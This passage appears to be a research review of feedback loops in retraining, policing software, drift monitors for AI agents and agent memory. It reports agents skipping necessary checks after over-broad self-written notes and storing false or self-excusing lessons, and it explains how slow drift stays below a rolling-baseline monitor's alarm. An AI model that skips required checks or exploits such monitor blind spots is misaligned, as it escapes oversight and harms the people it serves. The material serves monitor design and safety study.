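Brown and colleagues also considered keeping a model fixed until the data settle before retraining it. In this example, with *e* = 0.4, each retraining would cover a third of the remaining distance instead of a fifth. This approach needs fewer retrainings, but the engineer has to wait between them, and the threshold is still 1/2.

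Memory does less harm if new data replace some of the old data instead of adding to them. Brown and colleagues describe a version that keeps most of the previous data each round and blends in a fixed share of the current response. This resembles a rolling reference, which is continually updated from recent behaviour. With *e* = 0.5 and a share of 0.1, the running example still settles at 20, but it takes about 14 rounds instead of one to cover half the distance.

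Blending makes the reference change more slowly, which can stop a loop from oscillating but does not make its stable point more accurate. At *e* = −1.5, the version without memory swings ever more widely, while one that blends in half of each new response settles at 4.

Two later papers relax the assumptions further. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the response to a given model to change over time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that in practice there is no clear way to check whether the data follow a fixed rule or how sensitive the data are to the model.

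### Errors that pass from round to round

With a finite batch of data, each retrained model also contains some sampling error. Using that model changes the next batch, so part of the error passes to the next model:

new error = fresh sampling error + *a* × old error

*a* is the share of a small change in the model that survives one retraining. In the running example without memory, *a* equals *e*. If the fresh errors are independent and have variance *s*², the variance of the total error approaches *s*²/(1 − *a*²). Error bars based on the latest batch alone account only for *s*², so nominal 95% intervals would contain their target about 91% of the time for *a* = 0.5 and about 61% for *a* = 0.9.

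*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form of this calculation and tests it on a simulated loan market, where higher interest rates drive away the safer borrowers. In the version with strong feedback, *a* was about 0.57, for which the formula above predicts coverage of 89%. The simulation was repeated 10,000 times, each with 20 rounds of 10,000 observations. After the last round, 88.8% of the usual 95% intervals contained the model that unlimited data would have produced. When the intervals were widened to allow for the remaining distance to the stable point, still only 92.1% contained that point. Including the inherited error raised these figures to 94.7% and 96.6%. Only 4.4% of intervals from a single round of training contained the stable point.

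The correction made almost no difference when feedback was mild. In one test, a router learned whether to send questions to the fast or the slow mode of a small language model. It made five attempts at each question, choosing a mode for each attempt, then trained on the mode that had produced the best one. The value of *a* was about 0.07, and the intervals contained the stable point 98.6% of the time whether or not they accounted for the inherited error. Repeated retraining still mattered, since the interval from a single round contained the stable point only 84.9% of the time.

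Computing the inherited error requires estimating how the model affects the data. When this effect is unknown, Gao and colleagues propose deploying slightly altered models and comparing the resulting data. Even correct error bars describe uncertainty about the stable point, so in the software fault example they would narrow around 20 while the true average was 10.

### Predictive policing

Some police forces decide where to send patrols using software that predicts where crime will occur. Pagan and colleagues note that this software learns only about crime in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show how the software can therefore send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

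In a simplified example with invented numbers, district A has twice as much crime as district B, so a patrol in A finds twice as many incidents. Both districts start with 100 recorded incidents, and each day the police divide their patrols in proportion to all the incidents recorded so far. If patrols were divided in proportion to actual crime, A would get two-thirds of them. But by the time A has 10,000 recorded incidents, B has only about 1,000, and A gets 91% of the patrols. When A reaches a million, its share is 99%. A's share keeps growing because each patrol there finds more crime, and the extra records bring more patrols.

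Ensign and colleagues propose changing the software's input data but not the software itself. In their model, this stops the runaway loop and lets the system learn the true crime rates. For the two districts, the police could record incidents per patrol instead of total incidents. A's daily entry would then be twice B's no matter how the police divided their patrols, and A's share would settle at two-thirds.

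This adjustment requires an accurate log of patrols and at least some patrols in both districts. It also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record a given crime in either place. If they record more of what they see in A, dividing by the number of patrols does not remove that bias. Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues mention, in which case the true rates change with the predictions.

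Residents' crime reports do not depend on where the police go. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the runaway loop but cannot remove it without their correction. In the example, suppose residents report 20 incidents a day in A and 10 in B, while patrols would find 20 a day if they all went to A and 10 if they all went to B. Without the correction, A's share of patrols settles at about 73%. If the software used only residents' reports, and residents of both districts were equally likely to report a crime, A's share would settle at two-thirds.

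## Monitors whose baseline follows the behaviour they watch

The police software worked from records that its own patrols had shaped. A monitor can have a similar problem if it defines normal behaviour by what an agent has done recently. When the agent changes slowly, the definition of normal changes with it, and the monitor may never raise an alarm. The agent doesn't need permission to edit the baseline, because the monitor updates it from the agent's ordinary activity.

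Drift detection checks whether a stream of data has changed over time. Many methods calculate a measure, such as an error rate, over two windows of data and flag drift if the difference exceeds a threshold. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses two versions. With a rolling reference, both windows slide forward together, so the monitor compares each stretch of data with the one just before it. With a frozen reference, the monitor compares each new stretch with a fixed set collected before any drift.

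### The blind spot of a rolling average

Suppose a monitor tracks one number, such as how many files an agent changes per task. The number rises by *d* a day. Each day the baseline closes a fraction *a* of the gap between itself and the agent's behaviour, so:

next gap = (1 − *a*) × gap + *d*

The gap stops growing when the baseline moves as far each day as the behaviour does. That happens when *a* × gap = *d*, or gap = *d*/*a*.

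With *d* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.05, the gap settles at 2, so an alarm set at 3 never sounds. After 100 days, the behaviour has moved by 10 and the baseline by about 8. With a frozen baseline, the gap grows by 0.1 a day and triggers the alarm after about 30 days.

Any drift slower than 0.15 a day (*a* times the alarm level) never triggers this alarm on its own. At 0.14 a day, the behaviour would move by 51 in a year. Random variation would sometimes push the gap over 3, but those alarms would be easy to dismiss as isolated false ones.

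A sudden jump of 5 would set off the alarm with either kind of baseline. The rolling baseline would then catch up, and the alarm would stop after 10 days whether or not anyone had dealt with the cause. The table compares three update speeds, with the alarm threshold set at 3.

| Share of the gap closed each day | Drift needed to trigger the alarm | Days to the alarm at a drift of 0.1 a day | Duration of the alarm after a jump of 5 |
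|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 0.15 a day | Never | 10 days |
| 2% | More than 0.06 a day | 46 | 26 days |
| 0% (frozen) | Any steady drift | 30 | Until someone resets the baseline |

Updating the baseline more slowly shrinks the blind spot, but it also prolongs a useless alarm if the jump was harmless. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a related trade-off in window size, where small windows are better at catching sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, and large windows may miss rapid changes.

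The reference in the first section also settled 2 behind a rising true value. That lag was an error, but here the gap is the monitor's signal, and a baseline that follows the agent removes it. A baseline should follow changes in the world but not faults in the agent, and the size of the gap does not show which caused it.

Some monitors use both a fixed and a moving reference. *Q-TRACE* (Chongder, 2026) describes one that looks for signs of an eavesdropper in quantum key distribution, where two parties use light pulses to create a shared secret key. The monitor fixes its model of each link using data collected when the link is commissioned, and gives each of its tests a moving reference to make them robust to ordinary drift. Neither reference can reveal attacks that leave no trace in the measurements.

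### A simulated agent that drifts within the rules

In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) compared the two kinds of reference on a simulated agent that chose one of six tools at each of 300 steps. For the first 50 steps, the agent had a 75% chance of picking a safe tool, 20% for a moderately risky one and 5% for a risky one. The chances then shifted steadily towards 15%, 75% and 10%. No rule forbade any of the tools, so a checker that looked at one action at a time raised no alarms.

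The rolling detector used a 30-step window to compare the proportions of tools in the agent's latest choices with those in its own history. Its score was 0 if the proportions were identical and rose as they diverged. It peaked at 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by step 299. Fernandez attributes the fall to drifted behaviour filling the history.

The other detector used a snapshot of the first 50 steps, taken when the operator admitted the agent to the system, and never updated it. Its score crossed the alarm level of 0.20 at step 256 and ended at 0.217. The two scores are on different scales, so the rolling detector's higher final figure does not mean it was more sensitive. The frozen score also includes the average riskiness of the tools and how much work the agent delegated. It was already about 0.15 for the first 50 steps.

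The evidence that the rolling detector absorbed the drift is weak. It comes from one run of each of three scenarios, and in the other two the score fell by only 0.026 and 0.039 from its peak. The simple model above predicts that the gap levels off under a steady drift rather than falling, so chance differences between 30-step samples may explain part of the drop. Fernandez expects the rolling score to approach zero in a long run. That would happen in the simple model only after the drift ended, and the 1,000-step results include only the frozen score.

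The frozen detector's results are more consistent. In the 1,000-step version of the same scenario, its score crossed the alarm level later, at step 794. Fernandez also built an agent in LangGraph, a common agent framework, with a scripted stand-in for the language model. Over six runs, the alarm came an average of 126 steps after the drift began, with a standard deviation of 8.

Fernandez, the sole author, built the drift into every test, and most of the tests were simulations. In every scenario the drift was something to catch, so the experiments did not measure how often a frozen baseline would flag a harmless change.

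### When a frozen baseline goes stale

Harmless changes can set off a frozen detector almost constantly. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested one on a simulated decision-making program that faced three levels of demand. The detector's reference data came from the middle level. They ran it on 15 batches of fault-free data from each level, and it raised alarms on all 15 at low demand, none at middle demand and 14 at high demand.

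The detector raised an alarm on 29 of the 45 fault-free batches, or 64%. The data in those batches did differ from the reference, and Zhu and Chang treat an alarm as a request to recompute the reference, not as evidence of a fault. But an operator looking for faults would have investigated 29 alarms, found nothing, and might well have ignored later ones.

Chongder found a similar result on hardware, using an IBM quantum processor to imitate 33 links. In the preplanned analysis, the reference came from different operating conditions, and every monitor tested raised alarms on links that were not under attack. With a reference from matching conditions, Chongder's monitor detected the eavesdropper in all 14 attacked cases and raised no alarms in the 66 cases without one. Both studies used a fixed reference, and its usefulness depended on whether conditions still matched.

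A stale reference can also make real failures harder to pick out. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that fail silently, such as a customer-service agent that ends a conversation politely without changing the booking. Their monitor builds its reference from trusted runs, which are those the final state of the booking database showed to be successful. It measures the language model's internal activity before each action and scores a run by the step where that activity is furthest from the trusted runs' average.

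They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC was 0.818 on the original agent's runs. They then made the agent's word choices more random and scored 150 new runs. AUROC was 0.793 with the old reference and 0.814 with a reference rebuilt from the changed agent's trusted runs.

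The recovery of 0.021 is small, and Naagarajan and Streif give no margin of error for it. In another of their tests, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.045 across three batches of runs from the more random agent. Scoring the same runs against both references removes some of that variation from the comparison, but the recovery is still weak evidence by itself.

AUROC also misses some of the harm a stale reference can do. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score rose by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same while the number of alarms increased. Suppose the scores of good runs follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 10% of them. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags about 39%. Zhu and Chang counted alarms, which may be one reason staleness looks so much worse in their study.

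Adaptive baselines may also detect some problems faster. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shukla in which monitors of this type detected goal drift, safety violations, sudden changes in trust and cost spikes faster than static thresholds did. One likely reason is that a static threshold has to allow for months of ordinary variation, whereas an adaptive one can stay closer to current behaviour. Adaptive monitors still miss changes slow enough for the baseline to follow.

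### What a frozen baseline can miss

A monitor with a frozen baseline can still miss slow drift. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots. A model predicted each robot's next readings, and three kinds of detector compared its errors with those from the 300 steps before the drift began. The detectors almost never raised an alarm in the remaining 700 steps if the drift was below a certain rate, but almost always did if it was slightly faster. They might have caught some of the slower drifts in a longer test.

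No detector caught drift that rose and fell in a regular wave. This may be partly because the waves stayed smaller than the steady drift, which accumulated. At one moderate rate of steady drift, a one-legged robot fell over before any detector triggered, on average 25 steps after the drift began.

A frozen baseline also sets a low standard for a system that is supposed to improve. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). To pass, an update had to improve on at least one measure and be no more than 0.05 worse on the other.

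In one simulation, each update made one measure 0.025 worse and the other 0.0125 better, alternating which one got worse. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 0.0125, and twenty updates would lower each by 0.125. A rule that compared each update only with the latest approved version found every change acceptable, so both measures kept falling.

In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between 10 rounds of decline and 10 of improvement. This time the rule that compared every update with the original version did worst. Once the software had improved, an update could lose most of the gain and still pass. Its results resembled those of approving every update, while comparing updates with the latest version gave the best average performance.

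Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. This prevented the slide in the first simulation and much of the swinging in the second, but the stricter testing gave a somewhat lower average than comparing with only the latest version. They advise against the method if the versions' relative performance keeps changing over time, because old test results are then a poor guide to future performance.

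### Adjusting the baseline without replacing it

A monitor can sometimes allow for a harmless change without adding the agent's recent behaviour to its reference. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition caused by infection. The software remains reliable if a hospital starts treating more young adults, whose risk is easier to predict, but it may fail if a new microbe makes children severely ill, even though the mix of patients has not changed.

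Their method handles the first case by giving some of the reference data more weight. In a made-up example, half the reference patients are young and half are old, and the software's average error is 2 for the young and 6 for the old, or 4 overall. If 80% of new patients are young, the expected error falls to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. An observed error of 4 would then be a warning sign, even though it matches the old average.

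One part of the monitor tracks only the inputs and starts reweighting the reference when their mix changes. Another part tests whether the errors still fit the reweighted reference and raises an alarm if they do not. Once reweighting starts, the monitor adds no new cases to the reference, so later mistakes cannot enter it.

Prinster and colleagues tested their monitor on a medical spending dataset with a harmless shift they had introduced. A standard monitor raised unnecessary alarms, while theirs adapted. On a set of small photographs, their monitor raised an alarm when severe brightening affected 70% of the images, but not when mild brightening affected fewer than half.

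The method needs the true outcome of each new case. It also needs reference cases that resemble the new ones, since no weighting of young and middle-aged patients can represent the very old. Without similar reference cases, the monitor should raise an alarm instead of adapting.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is to reweight by type of task. An agent that receives harder tasks may change more files even if it behaves the same way on each type of task. But if the agent chooses or classifies its own tasks, its mistakes can affect the weights and therefore the baseline.

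### When to refresh a baseline, and who should decide

An alarm from a frozen baseline is a reason to find out what changed. If software reset the baseline to recent behaviour after every alarm, the frozen baseline would become a rolling one that moves in jumps. With a drift of 0.1 a day and an alarm threshold of 3, the baseline would reset every 30 days and move by about 36 in a year.

A refresh makes sense once someone has traced the change to a known cause, such as a new software setting, and has evidence from outside the agent that the new behaviour is acceptable. Where conditions recur, several frozen references may work better than one that moves. In Zhu and Chang's simulation, an operator could keep a reference for each level of demand and measure demand to choose between them. Zhu and Chang ran the refresh procedure only on the original data, to check that it worked as programmed,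 so their experiment did not test whether fresh data would repair a stale reference.

The new reference data should come from runs whose success someone has confirmed independently. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of including failures by adding failed runs to a set of 21 trusted ones. When failures made up 30% of the set, the AUROC of a monitor that read internal activity barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849. The AUROC of a monitor that compared the text of each run with trusted text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Most steps in a failed run look normal, so the failed runs had little effect on the average internal activity, but the text monitor treated each run as a single item, including its distinctive ending.

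The monitor's own verdicts are a poor way to choose reference runs. Suppose a monitor flags the most unusual 10% of good runs, and a team rebuilds the reference from the runs it passed, again setting the threshold to flag 10%. The new threshold passes only 81% of good runs, because the team has already discarded the most unusual ones. After ten refreshes it would pass about 31%. This loop makes the alarm too sensitive, which is the opposite of the problem with the rolling average.

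Before adopting a new baseline, the team should check that the monitor still catches known problems when using it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that compares prompts with stored examples of good and bad tasks. Users mark its alerts as right or wrong, and the software uses their answers to propose new examples. It then runs the same evaluation on the original and proposed sets to catch any drop in performance. Users mark only alerts, so someone would also need to label a random sample of the other cases to find what the monitor missed.

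The team should also compare the proposed baseline with the original and every approved version since, as Feng and colleagues do with software updates. If each refresh could move the baseline by up to 2, five refreshes could move it by 10. A separate limit on the total distance from the original would prompt a fuller review before the baseline moved that far.

The agent can collect evidence and propose a refresh, but someone who can check the outcomes independently should decide whether to make it. The agent should not be able to alter the stored versions. A rule fixed in advance could handle routine changes in the mix of tasks, so that people need to review only changes in how the agent performs the same kind of task. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that each deployment needs its own calibration and periodic rechecks, so an organisation that freezes its baselines has to set aside staff time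 to maintain them.

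## An agent that answers from notes it has written itself

An agent's mistakes can gradually become part of the notes it relies on, much as its behaviour gradually becomes part of a monitor's rolling baseline. Many agents save their conclusions as notes and look them up when a related question arises. A wrong note can lead to a wrong answer, which the agent saves as another note. The next lookup may then find two wrong notes that agree.

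*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that build towers out of blocks. One agent had written in its memory file that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent was one of the weakest builders in its group. When the researchers erased the belief from the file, the agent built taller towers.

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a simple version of the loop thousands of times to measure how such errors spread.

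### The loop step by step

1. The store starts with ten records about one invented topic, such as the third-quarter revenue of a company called Palgrove Dynamics. Some records give the true figure (28.35M) and the others give a false one that differs by a digit (28.36M).
2. A program picks eight records at random and shows them to a language model with a plain question about the figure.
3. The model answers.
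4. The program adds the answer to the store as a new record.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model has answered 150 times and the store holds 160 records.

The prompt doesn't reveal the true figure or warn that records may be wrong. The topics are invented, so the models could not have learned the answers in training, and the researchers always knew which records were false. Nobody tampers with the store after the start, so every false record added later is an answer the model gave in good faith.

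In the main experiment, nine of the ten starting records were false. Chen and colleagues first tried five openly available models on three topics each. They then ran each model on 44 new topics, which gave 220 runs.

### The append-only ceiling

The store is append-only (the program never alters or deletes records), so the one true starting record stays in it. If all 150 answers are false, the store ends with 9 + 150 = 159 false records out of 160, or 99.4%, the maximum for any run. If five of the ten starting records had been true, the maximum would have been 155 out of 160, or 97%.

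Engineers also make audit logs append-only so that nobody can hide a change, but the entries can still be false. Even if the log keeps a true record, the agent may not see it. If only one of 160 records is true, a random selection of eight will include it 5% of the time.

### Two outcomes

Chen and colleagues use the term capture for runs that end with more than half of the records in the store false. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended in capture, and another 39 ended with at most 30.6% of the records false. Only the remaining 8 runs (3.6%) ended between 30.6% and 51.2%, a range that would contain about 21% of runs if outcomes were evenly spread.

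The average final share of false records was 79%, but only 18 of the 220 runs ended within ten percentage points of that figure. The average was 16% in the lower group and 95% in the upper group.

Two of the 44 runs of the model gemma-3-27b show how far apart the outcomes can be. Chen and colleagues chose the runs with the lowest and highest final shares, and broke ties by taking the lowest-numbered run.

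| Answers so far | False share, recovering run | False share, captured run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 91% |
| 4 | 71% | 93% |
| 21 | 32% | 97% |
| 150 | 7% | 99.4% |

Both runs began with the model reading seven false records and one true record. In the first run, the model's first answer gave the true figure, as did 148 of its 150 answers overall. In the second, its first answer gave the false figure, and it never gave the true one. The runs had the same starting proportion of false records but used different topics and figures.

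The direction was often clear after the first few answers. In the first 15 runs, Chen and colleagues compared the false share at that point with its starting level. The early rise or fall matched the final outcome in 12 of the runs, and waiting until step 30 did not improve the prediction.

### The copy function

To explain which way a run goes, Chen and colleagues used counts from the runs to measure each model's copy function, which is the probability that the model answers falsely given the share of false records among those it has just read. The table gives part of each model's function, measured on the 44 topics, along with the capture rates. When all eight records were false, every model gave a false answer essentially every time.

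| Model | False answers with 4 of 8 records false | With 6 of 8 | With 7 of 8 | Capture rate simulated from the copy function | Actual capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 3% | 10% | 93% | 61% | 68% |
| granite-4.1-8b | 27% | 59% | 86% | 80% | 70% |
| phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 81% | 73% |
| ministral-8b | 21% | 71% | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| qwen3-8b | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

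The first few answers matter so much because each one changes the chance that the next is false. For gemma, a selection of eight initially includes the one true record 80% of the time, so the chance of a false first answer is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 94%. If that answer is false, the chance of a false second answer rises to 95%. If it is true, the store has two true records out of 11, the model reads both about half the time, and the chance of a false second answer drops to 51%.

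For the simulated rates, Chen and colleagues replaced each model with random draws from its copy function and ran the same loop. The simulation put the five models in the right order, partly because the copy functions came from the same runs. But when the team measured the copy functions on half the topics and predicted the other half, the capture rates were still off by only 7 or 8 percentage points on average. Copy functions from the original three topics did much worse, predicting a capture rate of about 9% for gemma when the actual rate was 68%.

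### Why the copy function is not the full explanation

Two results for gemma do not fit a single copy function. If each answer were an independent draw from the probabilities in the table, about 9 of gemma's 44 runs would have contained no true answers, but 28 contained none.

The other result is that 10 of 20 runs ended in capture even though their stores started with only one false record in ten. False records should almost never have taken over these stores, because Gemma gave a false answer only 3% of the time when one of the eight records was false, and 10% of the time when six were.

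One possible explanation is that the model tends to favour one of the two figures for reasons unrelated to truth, such as its digits or its position in the prompt. The favoured figure would be true on some topics and false on others. A run that starts 90% false reaches an even mix only if the model has been giving the true figure, so the data for the middle of the copy function would come mostly from topics where the model favours the true figure. This would make the model look better at rejecting false records than it is.

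The variation between runs is consistent with this. In the 220 runs, the topic accounted for 58% of the variation in the final false share and the choice of model for only 6%. Chen and colleagues also tested whether chance in the early answers explained the differences in outcomes. If successive answers were independent, starting with 80 records instead of 10 should have reduced the spread of outcomes by a factor of nearly three, but the spread barely changed. They conclude that something links one answer to the next, but leave the mechanism as an open question.

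### Real facts and larger models

A model answering questions about an invented company can rely only on the store. To test facts that a model might have learned in training, Chen and colleagues ran the loop with granite and ministral on 36 places and their capitals, using another real capital as each false answer. When 90% of the records were false at the start, about 17% of runs ended in capture, compared with 76% for the same two models on invented topics.

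When every record a model read was false, it gave the false capital 71% of the time for the facts it was least able to answer without the store, and 41% of the time for the facts it could answer best. Knowledge from training works here like the outside measurement in the drift model, because it pulls answers towards the truth without depending on the notes. It would not protect answers about a customer's address or last week's test results.

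Chen and colleagues also used the real facts to test a rule for whether false records will spread when they are rare. If a small share *f* of the store is false, about 8*f* of the selections contain one false record. Let *q* be the chance that the model copies it. The next answer is then false with a probability of about 8*f* × *q*. The false share grows if this is greater than *f*, which happens when *q* is above 1/8. The rule correctly predicted whether the false share would grow or shrink in 353 of 360 runs that started 10% false.

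This evidence is weaker than it appears. Only 19 of these runs ended in capture, so always predicting a fall could have been correct in as many as 341. The rule also relies on each run's own copying behaviour, so it can explain a run's direction only after the fact.

Larger models did not do better on invented topics. Chen and colleagues tested two older commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on 20 topics each, again starting from 90% false. They had predicted that fewer than half of the runs would end in capture, but 85% did, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of the 20 with GPT-4o.

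### What a falling score means

As false records build up, the agent's answers match the truth less often. An append-only store keeps every record, so the true one is still there, but the agent finds and uses it less consistently.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference by building stores with a chosen share of false records and asking each question eight times, with a new random selection each time. In stores that were 90% false, four models correctly answered 13% to 23% of questions on a single attempt, but 63% to 75% at least once in eight attempts. Across stores that were at least half false, the average gap between these two measures was 38 percentage points.

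A low score on a single attempt can therefore mean that the agent answers inconsistently, even though the store still has the information it needs. But the true answers are of limited use to someone who can't recognise them, since taking the most common of the eight answers would usually select the false one. Any agent that varies its answers also has more chances to be right in eight attempts than in one.

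As with the overwritten labels, the captured gemma run would score almost perfectly against its own notes, nearly all of which repeat the same false figure.

### Adding true records early

A grounding write adds a record to the store from a source known to be true. Chen and colleagues made 15 grounding writes during the 150 steps, either at the start, at even intervals or at the end. They ran each schedule with five models on three topics, starting from a store that was 90% false.

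| When the 15 true records were added | Runs ending in capture | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 of 15 | 0.20 |
| At even intervals | 5 of 15 | 0.33 |
| At the end | 6 of 15 | 0.40 |
| Never | 7 of 15 | 0.47 |

Early records have more effect because the store is still small. If nine of a store's ten records are false, adding one true record cuts the false share from 90% to 82%. If 149 of its 150 records are false, adding one true record cuts the false share from 99.3% to 98.7%. An early record also has more time to influence the answers that the agent saves later.

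The timing of the true records mattered more than their number. Five at the start gave a capture rate of 0.20, the same as fifteen, while forty-five at the end gave 0.47, the same as having none.

With only 15 runs per schedule, these rates are rough. The team once ran the experiment twice by accident, and two of the three rates changed by one run. The three topics were also unusually easy. Without grounding, the capture rate was 0.47 on them and 0.79 on the 44 later topics. The order of the schedules is more reliable, since it was the same in 1,980 further runs with 45, 75 or 120 grounding writes on the 44 topics. With 45 writes, the false share ended at an average of 59% of its maximum possible value when the writes came early and 77% when they came late.

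The true figure never changed in these experiments. If the stored facts could go out of date, early grounding would miss later changes, so some of the effort would have to go into updates. Someone also has to know which facts need grounding before the agent starts to rely on them.

### Checking new notes against old ones

A gate is a check that a proposed record must pass before it enters the store. One simple gate accepts an answer only if it agrees with the majority of the records the agent has just read. Chen and colleagues found that this gate helped or did no harm in all five models when the store started 10% false. When the store started 90% false, the gate made the outcome worse in all five, and every model's store ended about 99.3% false.

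The gate accepted false answers but rejected the true ones that could have corrected the store, because they disagreed with the majority. Differences between the models also disappeared. In a further test on seven topics, three models ended with average false shares of 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate, but all three reached about 99.4% with it.

A gate can do much better if it has something reliable to check against. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) ask a language model five times how strongly a source text supports a proposed fact, and store the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7 out of 1. To test this, they planted errors in two sets of real conversations so that half of the proposed facts were false. Among the facts that passed the gate, 34% were false in one set and 37% in the other.

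In both tests, however, Zhang and Li had already put the correct version of each fact into the agent's memory. Their gate could therefore compare a planted error with a true record, whereas the majority gate compared true answers with a mostly false store. Zhang and Li warn that consistency is only a proxy for correctness. Their gate also rejected 42% of the correct facts in one set, often because the support was implicit or spread over many turns of conversation.

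*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that selecting memories carefully helps in the longer term. It compared driving agents that stored their past runs with one whose memory contained only correct examples. An agent that saved every run fell further behind the one with correct examples over time. An agent that saved only runs that passed a strict check started worse but caught up, then did slightly better after about 2,000 runs.

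### Labelling where a note came from

Another proposal is to record the source of each note, so that the agent can give less weight to its own conclusions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing the source, author and supporting evidence with every note, and keeping direct observations separate from inferences.

Chen and colleagues found that showing the source of each record reduced capture in only two of the five models they tested on stores where 90% of the records were false at the start. One model's rate of copying false records fell from 80% to 22%, but another's rose from 31% to 58%.

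A label saying that the agent wrote a record helps little if the agent writes both true and false records. To test this, the researchers varied how well the labels matched the truth. Labels that marked true records as more reliable reduced the false share, while labels that did the opposite increased it. Random labels also did harm, with an average final false share of 86%, closer to the result for misleading labels than to the midpoint between misleading and accurate ones. When the researchers later added partly accurate labels, the false share did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so slightly more accurate labels may not give a better result.

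Labels are more promising where the source indicates reliability. In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), the software running the agent, rather than the agent itself, marks statements from the user as trusted. Anything the agent writes after reading an outside document in the same session is untrusted and expires after 20 sessions. If the agent merges notes, the result takes the lowest trust level among them, so rewriting an untrusted claim can't make it trusted. The labels are useful only to the extent that users are more reliable than documents, and a user's mistake would be stored as a trusted record.

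### How the agent finds and keeps its notes

Chen and colleagues' main results depend on picking records at random. Many real systems instead retrieve the records whose text is most similar to the question. When the researchers switched to this method in a test with two models and ten topics, the capture rate fell from 0.53 to 0.03 for stores that started 10% false and rose from 0.93 to 1.00 for stores that started 90% false.

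Random selection gives a minority figure, true or false, repeated chances to appear. Similarity ranking kept returning the same eight records, so the store moved towards whichever figure had the majority at the start. The ranking could not pick out the true figure, because the question contains the company's name but no number to compare. A team that uses similarity search should not rely on the capture rates from random selection, and it has even more reason to check the first few records.

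Many agents also change or delete their notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that a well-designed memory summarises records, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes records. The append-only ceiling does not apply to such a store. Deletion can remove false records but also the last true one, so a falling score could mean that the information really is gone.

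If the agent replaces old notes, the proportion that are wrong can level off. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a memory with a fixed number of slots. Suppose that at each update a correct slot has at most a 2% chance of becoming wrong, and a wrong slot has at least an 8% chance of becoming correct. In the long run, at most 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, of the slots will be wrong on average. This limit is useful only if something keeps correcting the wrong slots. If the agent checks them only against its other notes, the chance of correction may fall as errors spread.

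*Belief Memory* (2026) instead keeps competing explanations in the store. If an online service repeatedly fails to respond, the agent records both that the service may have broken down and that it may be temporarily limiting requests. Each explanation has a probability, which the agent updates with each new observation. The agent therefore has a reason to try the service again, whereas a single note that the service had failed might have stopped it from looking for new evidence. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a growing number of false observations would push these probabilities towards the wrong explanation, as false records did in their own store.

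Deleting a false note also may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that an agent can derive the same mistaken rule again from records of what it did while following it.

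## Agents that turn their own attempts into rules

Each note in the previous section recorded a single answer, and a mistake spread when the agent copied it. Many agents also write lessons, which are general rules drawn from past attempts at a task. A lesson works as reference data because the agent checks its later plans against it. To write one, the agent must judge what went wrong and when the advice applies, so it can repeat a mistake in different words each time it revises its lessons.

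*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes an early agent that played simple grid games without instructions and wrote prose summaries of what it had learned. It condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106. Along the way, it inferred from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited, filed this under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and treated it as fact from then on. Because the rule was written in prose, the agent could not test it automatically against the recorded game.

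### The self-confirmation trap

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, define the self-confirmation trap as an error that an agent makes during a task and then endorses or excuses in the lesson it stores. In their example, a task's rules prohibit paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. When an agent's attempt to pay with one fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The lesson still relies on the prohibited payment method, so an agent that follows it will repeat the error.

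A stored lesson is a trap if it recommends or justifies the agent's original action and the task's rules or feedback show that this action was wrong. The definition excludes an accurate note that the payment failed. It also excludes mistakes that first appear when the agent writes the lesson, although these also do harm.

Agents often make their lessons too broad. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents during minor coding chores that they didn't need to ask for confirmation. Of the 599 notes the agents wrote afterwards, 93% were broader than the instruction. In later simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company's payments go, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs with its notes, compared with under 1% without them.

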